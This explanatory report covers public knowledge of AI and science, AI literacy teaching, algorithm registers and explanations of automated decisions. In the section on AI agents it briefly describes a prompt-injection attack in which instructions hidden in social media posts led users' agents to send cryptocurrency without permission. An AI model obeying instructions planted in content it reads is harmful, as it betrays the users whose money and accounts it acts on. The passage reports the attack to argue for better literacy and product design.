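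Many residents of California, where many AI companies are based, are also unsure. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 17% thought AI had improved their access to public services at least slightly, while 37% answered "don't know", a response George and Klaus later discussed. A third agreed that they knew what personal information AI systems used or shared about them. Nobody checked whether they were right, which would have been difficult because residents would first have to find out which systems held their data.

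### Thinking that you understand

Many AI surveys rely on such self-ratings. The European Commission found that 37% of EU citizens felt well informed about the benefits of using AI in science and 35% about the risks. NCSES reports that in the 2020 Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey, 23% of Americans said they knew "a lot" about science, compared with an average of 7% across 15 countries that spend heavily on research. The figure was 2% in China and 4% in Japan. Differences that large probably reflect how modestly people describe themselves as much as what they know.

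People can also overestimate their own understanding. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked graduate students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. The students then wrote the fullest step-by-step explanations they could of how some of the devices worked, and rated their original understanding again. The ratings fell, and they fell further after the students tried to answer a question that required them to really understand the device, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards.

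Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. One cause, they suggested, is that people can work out a good deal about a device while looking at its parts, and they mistake this for an explanation they carry in their heads. Another is that people rarely have to explain how anything works, so they seldom discover the gap. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, because people can judge fairly well whether they know a fact by trying to recall it. Rozenblit and Keil did not find the illusion for procedures such as baking a cake or for the plots of films.

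Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect with AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). Explanations of individual predictions left people overconfident about how well they understood the whole model. The participants, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online, had no technical training. They were shown how much each input had pushed individual predictions up or down, and had to work out from this how the model behaved in general. After the researchers tested their understanding, the participants rated it lower than they had before.

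This means that a clear letter about her own case could make the woman whose housing payment stopped think she understands the agency's system. It also means that self-ratings are a poor measure of whether people know how a system works. They may be a better measure of whether people know who is responsible for it, since the name of the office that bought a system is a simple fact, like the name of a capital city. This is a guess based on the older experiments, and it would be easy to test.

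Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of AI and also asked them to rate it themselves, and the two measures matched only loosely. Most low scorers said they had a basic or working knowledge of AI, and only 13% said they had none. High scorers used AI tools about as often as everyone else, so frequent use does not seem to teach people much about what AI can do.

### Is understanding eroding?

None of these series convincingly shows that people know less than they once did. The drop in American science scores after 2014 was too small to be convincing, and the European scores fell mostly where the interview method changed. Americans knew about as much about politics in 1989 as in the 1940s. Awareness of AI is rising. Nobody has properly measured citizens' knowledge of responsibility or of outcomes even once, so we don't know whether they are losing either.

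A better argument for erosion is that knowledge can stay level while the amount there is to know grows. *Public Knowledge About S&T*, a chapter of the National Science Foundation's indicators, points out that the repeated quiz questions cover what schools taught when most respondents were young, while science keeps producing new ideas that adults would have to learn later. The public could therefore keep the same score on questions about electrons and continents and still fall further behind every year.

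Government AI is growing much faster than school science did. Suppose a keen citizen could name 7 of the American federal government's roughly 700 AI uses in 2023, and 18 of its more than 3,600 in 2025. She would know of more than twice as many uses, but the share she knew of would have halved, from 1% to 0.5%.

A citizen needs to know about the few systems that affect her, not all 3,600, most of which will never be used to decide anything about her. She also needs somebody independent to understand each of the others that could do serious harm. If the number of such systems grows fivefold while the number of auditors, specialist reporters and welfare advisers stays the same, society's understanding of them declines even if every citizen's quiz score rises. Surveys of the general public can't detect this decline, because a sample of a thousand adults may not include a single auditor.

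It is therefore plausible that oversight is thinning, but the data to confirm it don't exist yet. This would be a different problem from public ignorance. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research on public opinion about AI. Much of the existing work concerns what people feel about AI or expect from it.

### What a useful survey would ask

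A tracking survey could test all four kinds of understanding with a few questions that have right answers. Such questions would suit the country with the invented benefits agency.

| Kind of understanding | Question | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Which of these six public decisions does an AI system help to make? | Three are real and three are made up, so people who tick everything gain nothing |
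| Responsibility | Who could order the benefits agency to stop using its system: the minister, the mayor, the caseworker or the supplier? | Against the law and the contract (the minister) |
| Outcomes | Of every 100 households whose payments stop for a check, how many did nothing wrong? How many would it be with random checks? | Against audited figures (80 and 98), accepting answers within 10 |
| Mechanism | How does a claim come to get a high score? Rate your understanding, explain it, then rate it again. | Against the system's documentation, noting how far the rating falls |

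Pollsters would have to keep the wording and interview method the same each time, or they would have the same problem as the European science quiz. They would need about 1,100 people in each round to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. They would also have to update the answers whenever an agency replaced a system or changed its supplier, and publish the old answers alongside the new ones.

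The outcomes question works only if somebody knows the answer. If an agency has never counted the innocent households, pollsters have no figure to check responses against and should report that nobody knows the number.

Even a well-designed national survey would include very few people whose payments the agency had stopped. If the country has two million households and the agency stops 5,000 payments a year, a random sample of 1,000 households will include about two or three that lost a payment. The pollsters would need a separate sample from the agency's own list of claimants. With the claimants' permission, they could also check each answer against the agency's file to learn how many of the people flagged by the system knew about it. A third sample, of caseworkers, welfare advisers, local reporters and legislators' staff, would show whether the people everyone else relies on could answer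 the same questions.

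## Does teaching people more about science and AI make them better overseers?

If citizens know too little to oversee AI, the obvious remedy is to teach them. Scientists have been trying to teach the public about science for forty years, and researchers have learned a good deal about what this does and doesn't achieve.

### The deficit model

The best-known case for teaching the public about science is *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), a report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The geneticist Walter Bodmer led the group that wrote it. The report argued that nearly every public issue has a technical side, so voters who hear rival claims about acid rain or nuclear power need some background facts and a way to judge the evidence. It recommended that schools teach everyone science until the age of 16, that newspapers print more about science, and that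 scientists treat talking to the public as a duty.

Critics later called the thinking behind such efforts the *deficit model*, the view that public doubt about science or technology comes from a lack of knowledge and that supplying facts will remove it. The label is a little unfair to Bodmer's group, who included statistics, risk and the limits of science in what people should understand, and who warned that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus". But they also worried that hostility to science was weakening British industry and complained that some people seemed to want nuclear plants with no risk at all, so a reader could easily conclude that people who knew more would object less.

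In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised the deficit model for treating the public as passive, and asked scientists to hold a dialogue with people instead. The Royal Society revisited Bodmer's report in 2026 and says British scientists now follow this two-way approach. By 2000, critics of the model already had a famous example involving sheep.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Officials first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June they banned farmers in the area from moving or slaughtering sheep. They told the farmers the ban would last three weeks, but the last restrictions did not end until 2012.

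The three-week forecast had some basis. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that a lamb gets rid of about half the caesium in its body every 12 days. Officials had found lamb with radioactivity of 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, above the legal limit of 1,000. On clean grass, such a lamb would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 after three weeks.

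Scientists wrongly expected the soil to bind the caesium, so that new grass would be clean. They had learned this from lowland clay soils, but the hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so roots took it up again and sheep ate it with the new grass.

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne used long interviews with the hill farmers to explain why they stopped believing the scientists. The farmers knew little about caesium but a lot about sheep. When officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, they knew the flock would turn the little grass there was into "a desert in days". When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral spread on the ground would bind the caesium, farmers told them that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences. The scientists ignored the warning,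 but later quietly abandoned the experiment because of the problem the farmers had described.

The farmers also saw how the scientists got their numbers. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, until the man with the counter tested them again and got the number down to three. The readings were rough because it is hard to hold a counter steady against a sheep. This would not have been damaging if officials had admitted it, but their public statements sounded certain.

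Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear complex a few miles away where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. The scientists had good reason to disagree. Caesium comes in several forms that decay at different speeds, so the ratio between them shows its age. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and ten to one in older material from Sellafield, and the samples matched Chernobyl. But the scientists later acknowledged that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had asked for measurements taken on the hills before 1986, which would have helped to settle the question, but the agriculture ministry sent them figures from after the accident, and then some from the coast.

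When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted the scientists about Sellafield, many talked about the secrecy around the 1957 fire. He did not at first recognise this as an answer. The farmers were judging those making the claims by their record, much as Elizabeth Anderson recommends for people who can't check a scientific claim themselves.

A science lesson in June 1986 would have taught these farmers the wrong chemistry. Some farmers followed the experts' advice to hold on to their lambs and lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period. The farmers needed someone to ask which soil the forecast was based on. Asking that takes very little science, but the person asking has to know that soils differ and be able to reach someone who has to answer.

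The study covers only one case. Some farmers thought the scientists had known all along how long the caesium would last, while others thought the scientists were too arrogant to notice how little they knew. Interviews cannot show how many farmers held each view. Wynne plays down the contradiction because he thinks both views expressed the same threat to the farmers' standing as specialists. But the difference matters a good deal for oversight, because it determines whether the right response is an inquiry into concealment or soil sampling to fill a gap in knowledge.

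The farmers' relations with some of the experts did improve, but their trust in central government never recovered. Nisbet, who later worked on alternatives to the restrictions, reports that farmers helped the monitoring teams and talked through the results with them. Scientists from a nearby research institute became known for plain speaking because they were open about what they did not know.

### Do people who know more like science more?

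Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested the deficit model in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* by pooling 193 national surveys from 40 countries. For each survey, they estimated how well factual quiz scores predicted attitudes to science among people of the same age, sex and level of education.

The average effect was 0.08. If one person scores a standard deviation above another on the quiz, which is about the distance from the middle of the population to the top sixth, we should expect her attitude to be 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation and pick two people at random, the one who knows more would also be the more favourable about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if knowledge and attitude were unrelated.

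The effect was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general, about zero for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for views on what science can do for the environment. A quiz on biology and genetics predicted views on modified food better than a general quiz did, but the estimates add up to an effect of only about 0.07.

The link between scientific knowledge and attitudes to science is small but real. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. Other knowledge seems to matter too. In the 1996 British Social Attitudes Survey, the link depended partly on people's knowledge of the political setting in which science operates. *Attitudes to biotechnology* estimated what people would think if everyone knew as much as the best-informed members of the public. The estimated opinions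 differed from people's actual ones, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the application and the person.

These surveys give both sides of the old argument some support. Almost everywhere, people who know more about science tend to approve of it more, but the link is so weak that a government hoping to win people over with facts should expect little. The surveys also cannot show whether knowledge or approval comes first, since people who already like science probably read more about it.

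### When knowledge divides people

On some subjects, the average effect is small because two opposite effects nearly cancel out. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10 and tested them with a science quiz and numerical word problems. Concern fell very slightly as scores rose, whereas it should have risen if ignorance explained why some people were unconcerned.

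The researchers then compared people with different values. Those who favoured hierarchy and individualism rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and community rated it at 7.4. Higher scores went with slightly less worry in the first group (a correlation of −0.12) and slightly more in the second (0.08), so the gap between the groups was widest among the highest scorers.

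Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is sensible for each person. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends, as may a professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax, but neither opinion affects the climate. Better reasoning then makes people better at defending what their friends believe. Like the voter in Anthony Downs's theory, each person comes to no harm from their own mistaken belief, though the combined result harms everyone.

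In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics* (2017), Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff looked for the same pattern on six subjects. They found it for climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research, where politics or religion already divided Americans. They found little sign of it for nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Knowledge seems to deepen existing divisions rather than create new ones. If views on AI come to follow party lines, teaching people about it may start to deepen that division too.

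The explanation has held up less well than the survey results. In a later experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and other colleagues asked people to draw a conclusion from a small table of figures. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about gun control, those people's answers were the most divided along political lines. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no such link in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023).

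Teaching people something is also different from finding people who already know it. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark (2016) found in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* that almost no Americans could explain how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Lessons of 2 to 45 minutes produced lasting gains in understanding and made both liberals and conservatives more likely to accept that climate change is happening. In another experiment, a few accurate but misleading statistics had the opposite effect. People can learn from a short lesson, but what they conclude depends heavily on who chose the facts.

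People also have to want to learn. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (Fernbach et al., 2019) surveyed more than 2,000 people in the United States, France and Germany. The more strongly people opposed modified food, the lower they scored on a science quiz and the higher they rated their own understanding. The same was true of gene therapy but not of climate change. People who think they already understand a subject are unlikely to sign up for a course on it. But the quiz scores don't show that the opponents were wrong to object, because some people object to who owns the seeds.

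### The same question about AI

Researchers have begun to repeat these studies with AI, and the results are mixed. In *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, Cheung and Ho (2026) surveyed 1,002 people in Singapore in the spring of 2023. Respondents marked ten statements about delivery drones as true, false or not sure, and got an average of 3.7 right. Those who knew more tended to support the drones more, with a correlation of 0.25.

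That link disappeared (it fell to 0.02) once Cheung and Ho accounted for people's tendency to trust AI, whether they followed news about drones, their trust in scientists and the authorities, and how they saw the risks and benefits. Knowledge could still make a difference. Suppose that people read about drones, learn that they could reduce traffic, and support them for that reason. If we compare only people who see the same benefits, reading will seem to have no effect, because it worked by changing which benefits people saw. Cheung and Ho found that the figures fit this explanation. The figures would also fit if people liked drones first and read about them afterwards, and we can't tell which happened from one survey.

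In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that, contrary to the deficit model, people with less *AI literacy* (the knowledge and skills needed to use, judge and question AI systems) were keener to use AI. They were keener because AI seemed like magic to them, especially when it did things that seem to need a human being, such as writing a poem, and not because they thought it more capable or more ethical. The researchers point out that companies might benefit from aiming their AI products at such people, and that explaining how AI works could make it less appealing. If so, companies that sell AI are a poor choice to teach people about it.

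### Support is not oversight

Most of these studies measure whether people approve of a technology, but an overseer has to be able to tell good systems from bad ones.

Suppose two cities use AI to choose which benefit claims to check. Auditors have found that the first city's system works well and that the second city's picks claims almost at random. Half the residents of each city support their own system. If everyone takes a course on AI and support rises to 65% in both cities, the course is a success by the standard of the deficit model, even though residents are no better at overseeing either system. Now suppose that a different course raises support to 60% in the first city and cuts it to 30% in the second. This course fails by the same standard, because average support falls from 50% to 45%, but it has helped residents judge whether their city's system works.

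People who know the facts may also object, since even an accurate system can stop payments to innocent households. A better test of a course would measure whether people who took it can find out who is responsible for a system, ask for the right comparison, or notice when a minister hasn't answered the question. Only the last statement in the Singapore quiz came close to this. It was the false statement that Singaporean law makes it clear who is responsible when a drone has an accident. Someone who knew it was false would have had a good question to ask a member of parliament, whatever she thought of drones.

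### Courses, schools and the law

The best-known attempt to teach a whole population about AI is *Elements of AI*, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in Finland in 2018. They hoped to reach 1% of Finns, and more than a million people worldwide have since signed up. The course requires no programming skills. It explains what counts as AI, how computers search for solutions and weigh probabilities, how machine learning and neural networks work, and what AI may mean for society.

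The course mostly teaches how AI systems work in general. A woman whose housing payment stopped after she moved flat would learn that a system trained on past cases can pick up a misleading pattern. That is useful because it might prompt her to ask what the system had learned about people who move. She wouldn't learn whether the agency uses such a system, who bought it or how often it is wrong. A million sign-ups is impressive, but these were people interested enough to start, and enrolment figures don't show what anyone remembers a year later.

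Schools reach people who would never sign up for a course. In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a draft framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Its four parts are engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Pupils would learn to recognise when they are dealing with AI and to question what it produces, so the framework covers awareness better than most courses for adults do. It offers much less on which public body is responsible for a particular system, which varies by country and contract. Civics teachers may be better placed than computing teachers to teach this.

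The OECD also plans to test 15-year-olds' media and AI literacy in 2029 through PISA, its international survey. Pupils will work with simulated online tools instead of only answering questions about them, so the results should be more informative than self-ratings. One round will allow comparisons between countries, but the OECD would need a second, comparable round to show a trend.

European law on AI literacy has concentrated on people at work. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, in the form that first applied in February 2025, required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others who operate it for them, had enough AI literacy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a weaker version, under which it and national governments would encourage organisations to do this. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. Neither the original duty nor the Commission's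 proposal extended to people who are affected by AI systems but don't run them.

Training caseworkers is a smaller ambition than educating the public, but a benefits agency might get more from it. If caseworkers learn how often the system flags innocent people and how to report odd patterns, they can protect all the households the agency pays, at a tiny fraction of the cost of teaching those households. This works only if caseworkers are free to speak and somebody listens. In Australia, government lawyers understood that Robodebt was unlawful, but the scheme still went ahead.

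### Do lessons work, and do they last?

A controlled trial is the best way to measure the effect of a lesson, because it compares people who were taught with similar people who weren't. One small trial tested almost exactly the skill that an overseer of AI needs. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru had high-school students solve maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They randomly chose some of the students to first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly.

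Students accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the text were not significantly better at rejecting wrong suggestions, but they ignored more of the right ones, so they had become more suspicious without becoming more discerning. One trial of a short text with only a few students can't settle what a year of good teaching would do.

Much stronger evidence comes from Uganda, where Allen Nsangi, Daniel Semakula and colleagues (2017) taught people to judge claims about medical treatments. They wanted pupils to ask, for example, whether anyone had compared people who took a medicine with similar people who didn't. Citizens can ask the same kind of question about an AI system. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary schools either to teach nine lessons from a comic-style textbook or to carry on as usual, then tested more than 10,000 children. In a second trial, parents listened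 to either a podcast series on the same ideas or ordinary health announcements. The team tested the children and parents again a year later.

| Share who passed the test | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Children, soon after the lessons | 69% | 27% |
| Children, a year later | 80% | 52% |
| Parents, soon after the podcast | 71% | 38% |
| Parents, a year later | 47% | 40% |

The children kept most of what they had gained, and the other children partly caught up as they got older. The parents lost most of their gain, with their lead shrinking from 33 percentage points to about 7 within a year. This doesn't prove that adults forget faster, because the children had a teacher, a book and a whole term, while the parents had only a podcast. But a campaign to teach adults about AI is likely to look more like the podcast than the school term, and testing people only in the week it ends will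 greatly overestimate its lasting effect.

These trials don't show that children who pass the test will be better at overseeing anything. The researchers wrote the test to match what they taught, and a bad comparison is easier to spot on paper than in a minister's speech. But the trials do show that large numbers of ten-year-olds can learn to ask whether a claim rests on a fair comparison. That lesson also stays useful for much longer than facts about what AI can do, which change every few months.

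### Can lessons keep up with agents?

Nama (2026) argues in *Agentic Literacy Debt* that AI literacy is falling further behind because AI has started to act for people instead of only answering them. Most courses teach people to judge what an AI system produces. This assumes that people see the output, decide what to do, and can change their minds before anything happens. An AI agent with access to someone's email and bank account may take dozens of steps that the person never sees, and may spend money that the person can't get back.

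In one kind of attack that Nama describes, criminals hid instructions in public social media posts. When people's AI agents read the posts, the agents sent cryptocurrency without permission. Checking an AI system's work, the main skill that courses teach, would not have helped the victims, because nobody had shown them an answer to check.

Nama calls the gap a debt because he expects it to grow by itself. People who have given an agent wide permissions once do so more readily the next time. Agents start dealing with other agents, which makes the chain harder to follow. Organisations that skip the teaching for one product have nobody to provide it for the next. A national curriculum takes five to seven years to change, while new agents appear within months. Walter Lippmann made a similar complaint about citizenship textbooks in 1925.

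Nama's argument is plausible, but he offers no data on what users of agents understand, and he describes his evidence from healthcare and fraud as illustrative. People have long let solicitors and accountants act for them without watching every step, and most know that they should limit what the person may sign and ask for an account afterwards. Some of what Nama wants people to learn, such as what authority they are handing over and who is liable if something goes wrong, is the same good sense applied to AI agents. The draft European school framework has started to cover this in its section on managing AI.

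Nama's argument is stronger when he discusses the products rather than their users. He points out that someone who connects an agent to her email typically sees a single "Allow" button, with no list of what the agent may do and no obvious way to withdraw permission. The agent keeps a detailed log, but developers designed the log for finding bugs. A course can't teach her to set limits that the product doesn't offer, so Nama asks engineers to treat these design choices as part of people's education.

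He is mainly concerned with people who chose to use an agent. The woman who lost her housing payment never pressed "Allow". If her agency has an agent do its checks, an official will grant the permissions and a supplier will keep the log. Learning to supervise her own assistant won't help her find out what either of them did. To find out, she needs the agency to publish what it uses and to give her a reason for its decision that she can dispute.

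## Do public registers and explanations help people understand and contest decisions?

Governments that want to make automated decisions easier to understand mostly rely on two tools. An *algorithm register* is a public list of the automated systems an authority uses, with their purpose, data and responsible office. An individual explanation is an account of why a system treated a particular person as it did.

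### Inside a register entry

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020 (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, 2026). One entry by the Municipality of Amsterdam, *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating"), describes Smart Check, a machine learning model much like the system at the invented benefits agency. The city tested Smart Check from April to July 2023 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate.

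An applicant could learn a good deal from the entry. It lists the data the model used, including home address, housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits. It also describes how one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The entry provides an email address for questions and a link to the data protection assessment.

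The entry is much less useful on outcomes. According to the city, the model selected applications better than its staff did and treated different groups more equally. The city marks Smart Check as out of use since September 2023, but the entry still has those claims in the present tense, two years and at least one edit later. The city also promises a verdict on the pilot in the entry but never gives one there. An investigation carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund describes the project as a failure. In the live trial, the bias that the developers had worked to remove came back in a different form.

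Amsterdam was unusually open with people who knew what to ask for. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested documents, code and data in January 2023, the city complied immediately. Its journalists had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere. But for a resident who wanted to know whether Smart Check had worked, the journalists' reporting was a better source than the register.

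British entries can be harder to use. The Department for Work and Pensions withholds 17 fields from the entry for its model that screens benefit advances, including the model's name and version number. The department also reports "minimal concerns" about discrimination and links to a separate fairness assessment. Readers must follow that link, or read Civil Service World, to learn that the model was more likely to refer people who were not UK nationals.

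### How complete are the registers?

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from registers and similar inventories covering 72 countries. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible for it. Only the American federal inventory had a field for agencies to say how people could appeal. Two registers had fields for risks, and two had fields for whether anyone outside the agency had evaluated the system.

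Registers that cover more topics tend to be less complete. The American inventory covers 21 of the 23 topics that Das and Guha looked for, but on average agencies filled in only 55% of them. Argentina's covers five topics and is complete. The average American record still holds more information, with 11 to 12 topics filled in, but agencies often left the question about appeals blank.

Public registers omit many systems. The Dutch national register had 1,507 records, and a separate European repository had 168 records of Dutch systems, but Das and Guha could match only nine. For Britain, they matched six systems between lists of 133 and 135. They may have missed systems that appear under different names, and the lists have different rules for inclusion, but none of these lists can be close to complete.

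Voluntary registers have gaps. Peljto and colleagues cite research finding that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Compulsory disclosure helps, but sometimes only a little. Australia required most federal agencies to publish a statement on their use of AI by February 2025. ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* reports that six months after the deadline, researchers easily found statements from only 29 of 224 agencies. A deeper search found 101. Britain has done better. Its government met a target to publish records for all the tools covered by the rules that departments had identified by March 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* counts 125 records so far.

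It is also difficult to follow a system through a register over time. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) describes an attempt to match American entries from 2024 with those from 2025, which was hard partly because systems have no permanent identification numbers. A citizen who wants to know whether an agency fixed a problem may not be able to tell whether a later entry describes the same system. Some systems will also be deliberately hidden, because the database of high-risk systems required by the EU's AI Act has a section the public can't see for those used in policing, migration and border control.

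### Who reads them?

There is little evidence that ordinary citizens consult registers, and visitor figures are hard to find. In 2024, Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested one Dutch city's register on people who ought to find it useful: four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office (which handles complaints against the city), and two people from civil society groups. They studied the entry for Avola, software that applies welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies. Avola follows written rules and does not learn from data, so it should be easier to describe than most AI.

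The entry raised more questions for the outsiders than it answered. For example, it recorded only "Yes" for whether the city had assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights. De Troya and colleagues obtained the assessment. In response to a question about how the city measured errors, officials had written that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". One of the ombudsman's researchers thought the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power" and wanted to know how the system affected people rather than how it worked.

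If professionals who handle complaints can't get what they need from a register entry, a claimant probably can't either. This evidence comes from eight people in one city, so it doesn't show how registers work everywhere.

Registers may do more good inside government than outside it. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) concludes that they are a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. To fill in an entry, officials have to ask whether a system is justified, what law allows it and how they manage its risks. Some may fix or drop a system as a result, which would help even people who have never heard of the register.

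### Canada's visa applicants

Canada has published more than most governments do about a system that sorts visitor visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents with what applicants told one another on Reddit.

The first document is an algorithmic impact assessment, a standard questionnaire that the immigration department filled in. It has 65 questions about risks and 41 about what the department does to reduce them. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for more than a short answer. According to the assessment, the system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds that some applicants meet the eligibility conditions. Only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on every one without seeing the system's rules or analysis. The department rated the overall impact as moderate and the impact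 on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

The second document is a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. It identifies the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases using a series of questions, and praises it as transparent. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision trees because they are easier to explain.

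Neither document gives much detail on which facts about an applicant the tree uses or what makes an application "complex". The department also reports tests for bias and records of officers' overrides, but much of that material is not public.

To see what applicants understood, Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five immigration forums in September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. The researchers closely read the posts in the three topics specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total.

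Many applicants were trying to work out why Canada had refused them. One poster's friend, who needed a visa only to change planes, had declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Other users compared cases and suggested proving that you own property, including a letter from your employer granting leave, and avoiding any hint that you might want to stay.

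Applicants also shared information about waiting times. When the official estimate rose from around 210 days to more than 390, one user reasoned that the figure was an average of all applications, so an ordinary visitor visa should take half as long. Another reported getting an answer after 270 days. Others wondered whether having a US visa would speed up the process, or whether a family should apply together.

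The government's and applicants' accounts differed on three points. The government considered the system easy to interpret because its own experts could follow it, while applicants could not find out how much money was enough. The official documents describe bias testing by gender but have little on nationality or wealth, which applicants thought mattered a lot. They had some reason to worry about nationality, since the department first tried the system in 2018 on applicants from China and India. The department also saw little effect on people's rights, while applicants described delays and refusals that disrupted weddings, jobs and births. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but Canada had already refused them once, and she feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later.

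These posts come from perhaps 160 discussions among people who chose to write online, so they don't show what most applicants think. Nobody outside the department can check the posters' theories. Some of the advice may do harm. Das and colleagues suggest that people who guess at the criteria may tailor their applications to those guesses, which gives officers more to verify and slows the process for everyone. People with unusual circumstances also get less help, because few others have had a similar case.

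Applicants rarely mentioned the algorithm, and disclosing more about it might not have helped them much. The government had explained part of the mechanism, but applicants were asking about the standard officers use when they refuse visas. That standard has little to do with AI, so publishing the whole decision tree would not have revealed how much money an officer expects a passenger to have for a four-hour layover.

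### Three ways to explain a flagged claim

An individual explanation can be more useful than a register because it concerns the person's own case. Suppose the woman whose housing payment stopped after she moved flat had a score of 90, and the agency investigated every claim that scored above 70. The agency could explain this to her in three main ways.

The letter could list the factors that counted. For example, it might state that every claim starts at 20 points, and that she got 50 more for being recorded at two addresses, 15 for changing jobs and 5 for being a new claimant. She would learn a lot about how the system treated her, but she would also have to work out which factors to dispute, since she really did change jobs. The points may also be less exact than they look, since the effect of one fact can depend on the others.

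Another option is to describe the smallest change that would have altered the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), partly because an organisation can do it without revealing its model. The woman's letter might read: "If both our databases had shown the same moving date, your score would have been 40 and we would not have checked your claim." This points her to the error. But if she had kept her old job and been claiming for longer, her score would have been 70, which is also just low enough to avoid a check. An agency that wanted to avoid embarrassment could truthfully give her that explanation instead.

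The third option is a plain statement of reasons. The letter might tell her that the agency's records show her at two addresses in March, which she could dispute by sending her lease. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends short letters of this kind for decisions with serious consequences, along with a predictable way to have the decision reviewed. The letter doesn't mention a score, so she may not realise that an AI system was involved. She also can't tell whether the stated reason is the real one. If the system had flagged her mainly because she changed jobs, an official could still have searched her file for a more acceptable reason and given that instead. An auditor with access to the system would need the list of factors to catch this.

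### Do explanations improve understanding or only trust?

Experiments suggest that explanations can help people predict what a system will do but are less reliable at helping them notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some participants could see how it calculated its price.

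People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at predicting what it would do, but no better at deciding when to follow it. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting it, perhaps because they had too many figures to take in.

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne tested how well different types of explanation helped 127 people predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Explanations that described the smallest change that would have altered a decision helped more than no explanation, but no more than explanations that gave the decision's cause. Participants still found the smallest-change explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more. An agency that asked claimants which explanation they preferred would therefore learn little about which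 one they understood.

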